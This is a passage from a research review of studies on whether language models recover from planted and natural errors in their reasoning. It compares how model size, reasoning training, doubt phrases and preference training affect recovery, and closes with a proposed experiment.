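| Ministral 3B | 3 | −58 | −33 | −7 | −15 | −6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 | −56 | −11 | −7 | 0 | +2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | −35 | −7 | −17 | −3 | 0 |
| Ministral 8B | 8 | −29 | −6 | −2 | −10 | +3 |
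| Llama 4 Scout | 109 | −5 | −5 | +2 | 0 | −1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 | −3 | −7 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 675 | −8 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 685 | −6 | −6 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

With 100 problems per cell, differences of a few points are mostly noise, but the effect of model size on arithmetic errors is far larger. The paper's significance marks don't help separate real effects from noise, because Ministral 3B's six-point loss from extra text is marked at the highest level of significance while Llama 3.1 8B's 35-point loss is unmarked.

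Aravindan and Kejriwal had to guess the sizes of the five closed models. They put GPT-4o-mini at 8 billion parameters, Claude Haiku 4.5 at 500 billion and GPT-5.2 at 2 trillion. They argue that a logarithmic scale makes the exact numbers unimportant, although a tenfold mistake would still move a model by more than a third of the scale's range. The main result doesn't depend on the guesses, since a line through the eight open models alone has a slope of about 0.24 for arithmetic errors. The trend for changed units is less secure, because its slope among the open models is only about 0.07 and drops to 0.03 without Ministral 3B.

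The arithmetic results also don't fit a straight line well. Recovery improves steeply from 3 to 8 billion parameters and is much better at 109 billion, but doesn't improve further up to 685 billion. The study has no open model between 8 and 109 billion parameters, so its results can't show how well a 14-billion-parameter backbone would recover.

Size may not be the cause, either. All four large open models are mixtures of experts that use only 17 to 41 billion parameters for each token, and they also differ from the small models in their training. Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that they didn't separate the effects of training and size.

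### Interrupting a model's own reasoning

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports much better recovery in nine open reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they reply. The models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers tested them on 600 competition mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems, all of which every model had solved.

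They stopped each model's correct reasoning 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, made one of seven changes, and sampled eight continuations from the same model. Two changes were meant to be harmless. One added a correct step written by another model, and the other paraphrased everything written so far. Two more inserted noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three inserted a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or the opening of an unrelated chain of thought.

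Most models had majority robustness close to 100% after most of the changes. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was the weakest in every case. Early changes did more harm than late ones, probably because the model had less correct work to build on.

The best evidence on size comes from four Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of its R1 model. Von Recum and colleagues inserted up to five wrong steps into their solutions to logic problems, letting the model write a paragraph between one wrong step and the next. Accuracy was:

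| Model | After one wrong step | After five wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4 | 45.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2 | 84.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.4 | 93.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.9 | 94.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8 | 99.1 |

Most of the improvement in recovery from one wrong step comes between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The difference between the 7 and 14 billion parameter models is much larger after five wrong steps than after one. The largest R1-Distill model lost 4.2 points when the number of wrong steps rose from one to five, while QwQ-32B, which is the same size but was trained differently, lost less than one point.

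Part of the smallest model's failure may be unrelated to the wrong steps. The problems were chosen because every model had solved them, but a model that has solved a problem once won't necessarily solve it again, and a weak model's successes are more likely to include some luck.

Von Recum and colleagues swapped models at the 30% mark to test whether better reasoning before the interruption would help. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had a majority robustness of 65.3% when it continued its own reasoning and 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's. QwQ-32B scored 99.3% on its own reasoning and 97.1% on the small model's. Robustness therefore depended mostly on which model finished the solution.

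Error localisation also improves with size, but at different rates for different tasks. BIG-Bench Mistake, a benchmark by Tyen and colleagues, contains flawed solutions to five kinds of problem. The R1-Distill-Qwen models found the first wrong step in these percentages of cases:

| Task | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistep arithmetic | 55.3 | 88.2 | 86.8 | 89.4 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 51.6 | 72.8 | 87.8 | 86.3 |
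| Closing nested brackets | 9.4 | 19.6 | 39.7 | 42.4 |
| Logical deduction | 7.3 | 17.5 | 30.1 | 31.4 |
| Sorting words | 11.8 | 16.1 | 25.9 | 30.7 |

Performance on arithmetic levels off at 7 billion parameters, while even the largest of these models misses most of the errors in the last three tasks. The effect of training also varies by task. The thinking version of Qwen3-30B-A3B found 50.8% of errors in word sorting and the ordinary version only 2.8%, but on arithmetic they found 76.4% and 76.0%. A recovery test that uses only arithmetic errors could therefore miss gains from both model size and training.

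### What doubt contributes

After an interruption, the models often wrote phrases such as "Wait, no" or "let me refocus". Von Recum and colleagues had a language model label whether each of the next 20 sentences expressed doubt about the earlier reasoning. In uninterrupted reasoning, 15.3% of sentences did. The share rose after most types of interruption, especially noise and misleading text, and returned to normal within about five sentences. The share was slightly higher in solutions that reached the right answer.

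Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. The rewritten reasoning contained less than half the usual doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. Of the seven changes, this one lowered accuracy most consistently, although it was intended to be harmless. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is an important mechanism of recovery.

However, some of the lost accuracy may come from altered content rather than the change in the amount of doubt. GPT-5.1 compared samples of the paraphrases with the originals and judged 7% of those in mathematics and 8% of those in logic not to be equivalent.

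Adding "Wait" after the interruption is a more direct test, and it gave mixed results on the logic problems. When the interruption came 10% of the way through, "Wait" raised majority robustness by 20.5 points after an unrelated chain of thought, but by only 0.9 points after a wrong step and 1.1 after a false fact. The gains after wrong steps and false facts were mostly even smaller at later points. The models already recovered from most wrong steps, which left less room for improvement. Even so, the researchers' conclusion is broader than these results support. The results are evidence that expressing doubt helps a model return to the problem after a digression, but they give little evidence that it helps the model find a mistake.

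Recovery also takes extra text. After a wrong step, eight of the nine models wrote reasoning that was 9% to 32% longer than the original. The ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote reasoning about five times as long, but it did the same after a correct step, so the mistake was not the reason. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph instead lengthened the reasoning by 53% to 665%, with the largest increase in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. A test with a tight length limit could count slow recovery as failure.

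### Flawed beginnings and natural mistakes

Models recover more easily from a wrong step in the middle of a good solution than from a bad start. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled solutions to AIME problems from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They cut each chain of thought where the model first wrote "Alternatively" and made the model answer from that opening alone. When this early answer was wrong, the complete chain was on average 40 percentage points less likely to end correctly than when it was right. The gap was 33 points on the easiest third of the difficulty scale and 43 on the hardest, so it isn't only due to hard problems producing both bad openings and wrong answers.

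They then changed the opening themselves by taking the summary of a correct solution, deleting the statement of the answer, and altering the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy was 28.5% when its thinking started with this text, compared with 94.8% when the numbers were correct. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 37.0% and 71.4%, respectively.

The same 7-billion-parameter model got 94.2% of logic problems right after von Recum and colleagues gave it a wrong step. The two tests used different problems, but the position of the error probably matters more. Liao and colleagues gave the model a nearly finished solution with a wrong result, so it could just repeat that result. In von Recum and colleagues' test, the model still had most of the solution to write.

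Liao and colleagues also built LaBoR, a set of 53 competition problems with flawed openings written by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They kept only openings from which both that model and its 14-billion-parameter relative had failed to recover. Seven of the eight reasoning models they tested scored 3.7 to 11.4 points lower when continuing from these openings than when starting from the question alone. The largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost nothing. These losses are smaller than in the altered-summary test partly because the problems are so hard that even the best model solved only 47.2% of them.

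Results on natural mistakes are less encouraging for larger models. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut finished chains of thought three quarters of the way through and had the model rewrite the rest. Correct answers reappeared more often than wrong ones for all five models on all four benchmarks. They use this as a sign of reliability when combining answers by vote. Their method matched the best accuracy of ordinary majority voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens.

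Two of the models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, belong to the same family. This table shows how often each repeated its original answer:

| Benchmark | 20B, correct | 20B, wrong | 120B, correct | 120B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 55.4 | 14.0 | 66.0 | 22.3 |
| HMMT, February 2026 | 78.3 | 29.7 | 87.8 | 48.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 87.8 | 42.6 | 95.5 | 61.7 |
| Brumo 2025 | 82.8 | 39.0 | 83.8 | 56.7 |

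The larger model repeated its wrong answers more often on every benchmark. This is compatible with the finding that larger models recover better from planted errors, because the mistakes that remain in a stronger model's solutions are likely to be harder ones. But it means that recovery from planted errors is a poor predictor of how a large model handles its own mistakes. Even when a model changes a wrong answer, the new one may also be wrong.

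Timing affects recovery differently for natural and planted mistakes. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* reports a test in which Qwen3-4B continued from different points in its own failed solutions to AIME 2026 problems. In the examples shown, its success rate was high from early points, then dropped sharply at some stage and stayed low. Von Recum and colleagues interrupted correct solutions and found that early interruptions did the most harm. The two results are compatible because a longer piece of a failed solution contains more wrong reasoning, while a later interruption of a correct solution leaves more correct reasoning in place.

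Outside mathematics, small models seem to correct few of their natural mistakes. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) studied Qwen3-8B on tasks that require many calls to software tools. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judged that 83.7% of the attempts contained at least one error and that Qwen3-8B recovered from only 18.7% of the wrong steps. A mistake in these tasks can change the state of the software as well as the text, which makes it harder to undo.

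### Why the two main studies give different answers

Llama 3.1 8B lost 35 points after an arithmetic error in Aravindan and Kejriwal's test. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model built on the same family, still answered 95.0% of von Recum and colleagues' logic problems correctly after a wrong step. Both models have about 8 billion parameters, so size can't explain the difference.

Some of the difference comes from the tests. Von Recum and colleagues chose problems that every model could solve, and the models continued their own solutions at length. In Aravindan and Kejriwal's tests, the models continued short human-written solutions, which they described as someone else's work. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, wrote that "the partial solution had a typo".

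Tsui found that ordinary models correct a user's errors more readily than their own, so the source of the solution alone should have favoured Aravindan and Kejriwal's models. Reasoning models showed little or no such gap, and a few did slightly better with errors in their own text. The models' training is therefore a more likely explanation than the source of the solution.

Tsui's tests of models that can run with or without thinking support this. The table gives average accuracy after an error in the model's own text, over three sets of problems:

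| Model | Without thinking | Without thinking, "Wait" added | With thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7 | 86.8 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 32.8 | 85.6 | 87.6 |

Turning thinking on affected recovery far more than a 17-fold increase in model size did. Qwen3-14B with thinking recovered from wrong steps much more often than the 235-billion-parameter model without it.

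Adding "Wait" had a large effect here but almost none after a wrong step in von Recum and colleagues' test. Ordinary models rarely start checking their work unprompted, so the word prompts checks they would otherwise skip, while reasoning models usually start checking without it. Tsui traces the difference to training data. In four common collections of ordinary fine-tuning examples, the median number of words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "However", was zero, compared with 170 in OpenThoughts3, a collection of solutions by reasoning models.

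### Testing the same model before and after training

*Fragile Thoughts* and von Recum and colleagues' study both compare different models, so neither can show whether preference training improves recovery. Showing that requires testing the same model before and after training. A few studies do this, but mostly with training methods other than preference training.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) come closest to answering this question in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*. They used reinforcement learning to train R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on problems it already solved almost every time. The model was given the opening part of one of its rare wrong solutions and had to continue from there to the right answer. In one version, they chose the length of this prefix so that the model would succeed about half the time. In another, they always used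 the first half of the wrong solution.

They then tested recovery on 131 MATH-500 problems by giving each model the first 30% of one of its own wrong solutions. They also repeated the test with correct solutions:

| Reinforcement learning on | Average on five benchmarks | After a wrong prefix | After a correct prefix | Robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 40.6 | 38.3 | 70.3 | 0.54 |
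| Easy problems | 40.7 | 38.8 | 68.4 | 0.57 |
| Medium problems | 44.0 | 36.2 | 72.2 | 0.50 |
| Wrong prefixes, chosen length | 44.5 | 46.9 | 65.5 | 0.72 |
| Wrong prefixes, half the solution | 44.3 | 49.6 | 65.2 | 0.76 |

Training on medium problems and training on wrong prefixes raised benchmark accuracy by almost the same amount. But training on wrong prefixes raised recovery by 9 to 11 points, while training on medium problems made it slightly worse. This is direct evidence that accuracy can improve without any improvement in error correction.

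Training on wrong prefixes also led the model to make less use of correct ones, a drop of about five points. This drop explains part of the higher robustness ratio, but most of the increase comes from better recovery. Each model supplied its own wrong solutions, so these differed between models. Kim and colleagues tested a single small model on mathematics, and their method uses rewards rather than preference pairs.

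Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026), in *Forward versus Backward*, did use DPO. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on pairs of right and wrong GSM8K solutions and another on pairs of right and wrong verdicts about solutions. They then had each model solve test problems and check its own answers:

| Training | Accuracy | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 67.8 | 13.4 |
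| DPO on solutions | 86.6 | 44.7 | 10.2 |
| DPO on verdicts | 83.6 | 46.3 | 4.3 |

DPO on solutions made the model more accurate but worse at spotting the errors it still made. On 350 problems, the untrained model flagged 40 of its 59 wrong answers, and the trained one flagged 21 of 47. The remaining errors may have been harder to notice, though that probably doesn't fully explain the drop. Even if training had removed 12 errors that the model would have flagged, it should still have flagged about 28 of the other 47.

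The flags also became less reliable after DPO on solutions, when 40% were on wrong answers, compared with about half of the untrained model's flags. DPO on verdicts raised the share to 68%, but the test used only 250 problems, so this figure is based on 28 flags. Nikazad and Ramanujan suggest that preference training makes a model more confident in its output. They measured whether the model detects an error when asked to check, not whether it recovers from one while writing.

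The other before-and-after results come from other kinds of further training. After Tsui's supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between correcting errors in the user's text and correcting the model's own fell from 83% to 9% on trivial questions, from 97% to 35% on planted GSM8K errors, and from 89% to 21% on real language-model mistakes. On LaBoR, by contrast, further training seemed to hurt. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost 3.7 points when given a flawed opening, while two models fine-tuned from it lost 9.4 and 9.5. LaBoR has only 53 problems, so the difference is between losing two answers and losing five.

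None of these studies compares several preference methods on one backbone across several kinds of error. DiffCoT's corrupted-prefix test includes only two trained methods and one kind of replacement step, and the error recall reported for Self-Fix Step-DPO comes from a single backbone.

A decisive experiment would use one family of models with the same earlier training, for example at 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Researchers would train each size with whole-solution DPO, Step-DPO, planted errors, DiffCoT and Self-Fix Step-DPO, using the same problems and similar amounts of computation. They would compare the results with the model before this training, a version fine-tuned only on the chosen texts, and one trained by reinforcement learning. Without these comparisons, they could not rule out that a better recovery rate came from the extra training or from imitation.

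The test should vary the conditions that changed the results above:

| Condition | Versions to compare |
|---|---|
| Kind of error | Wrong arithmetic, a misquoted number, a missing term, a misreading of the problem, a false claim |
| Origin | A planted error, the model's own mistake, another model's mistake |
| Position | Early, middle and late in the solution |
| Consequences | The error stands alone, or later steps already depend on it |
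| Speaker | The user's message, or the model's own text |

Researchers should pair each corrupted prefix with a clean one of the same length and report accuracy after both, because the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy can rise when a model stops relying on correct steps. They should also test every method on the same set of wrong prefixes, as well as on each model's own mistakes, so that a method can't look better merely because its remaining errors are easier to correct.

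A hundred problems per condition would be too few, and one training run per method would not be enough. If two methods give different results on a quarter of the problems, an experiment needs about 780 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between them.

Step-DPO and training on planted errors use only correct prefixes, so they should raise accuracy more after a correct prefix than after a wrong one. DiffCoT and Self-Fix Step-DPO should improve recovery from wrong steps, and if the model learns a general skill, the improvement should extend to errors that weren't in the training data.
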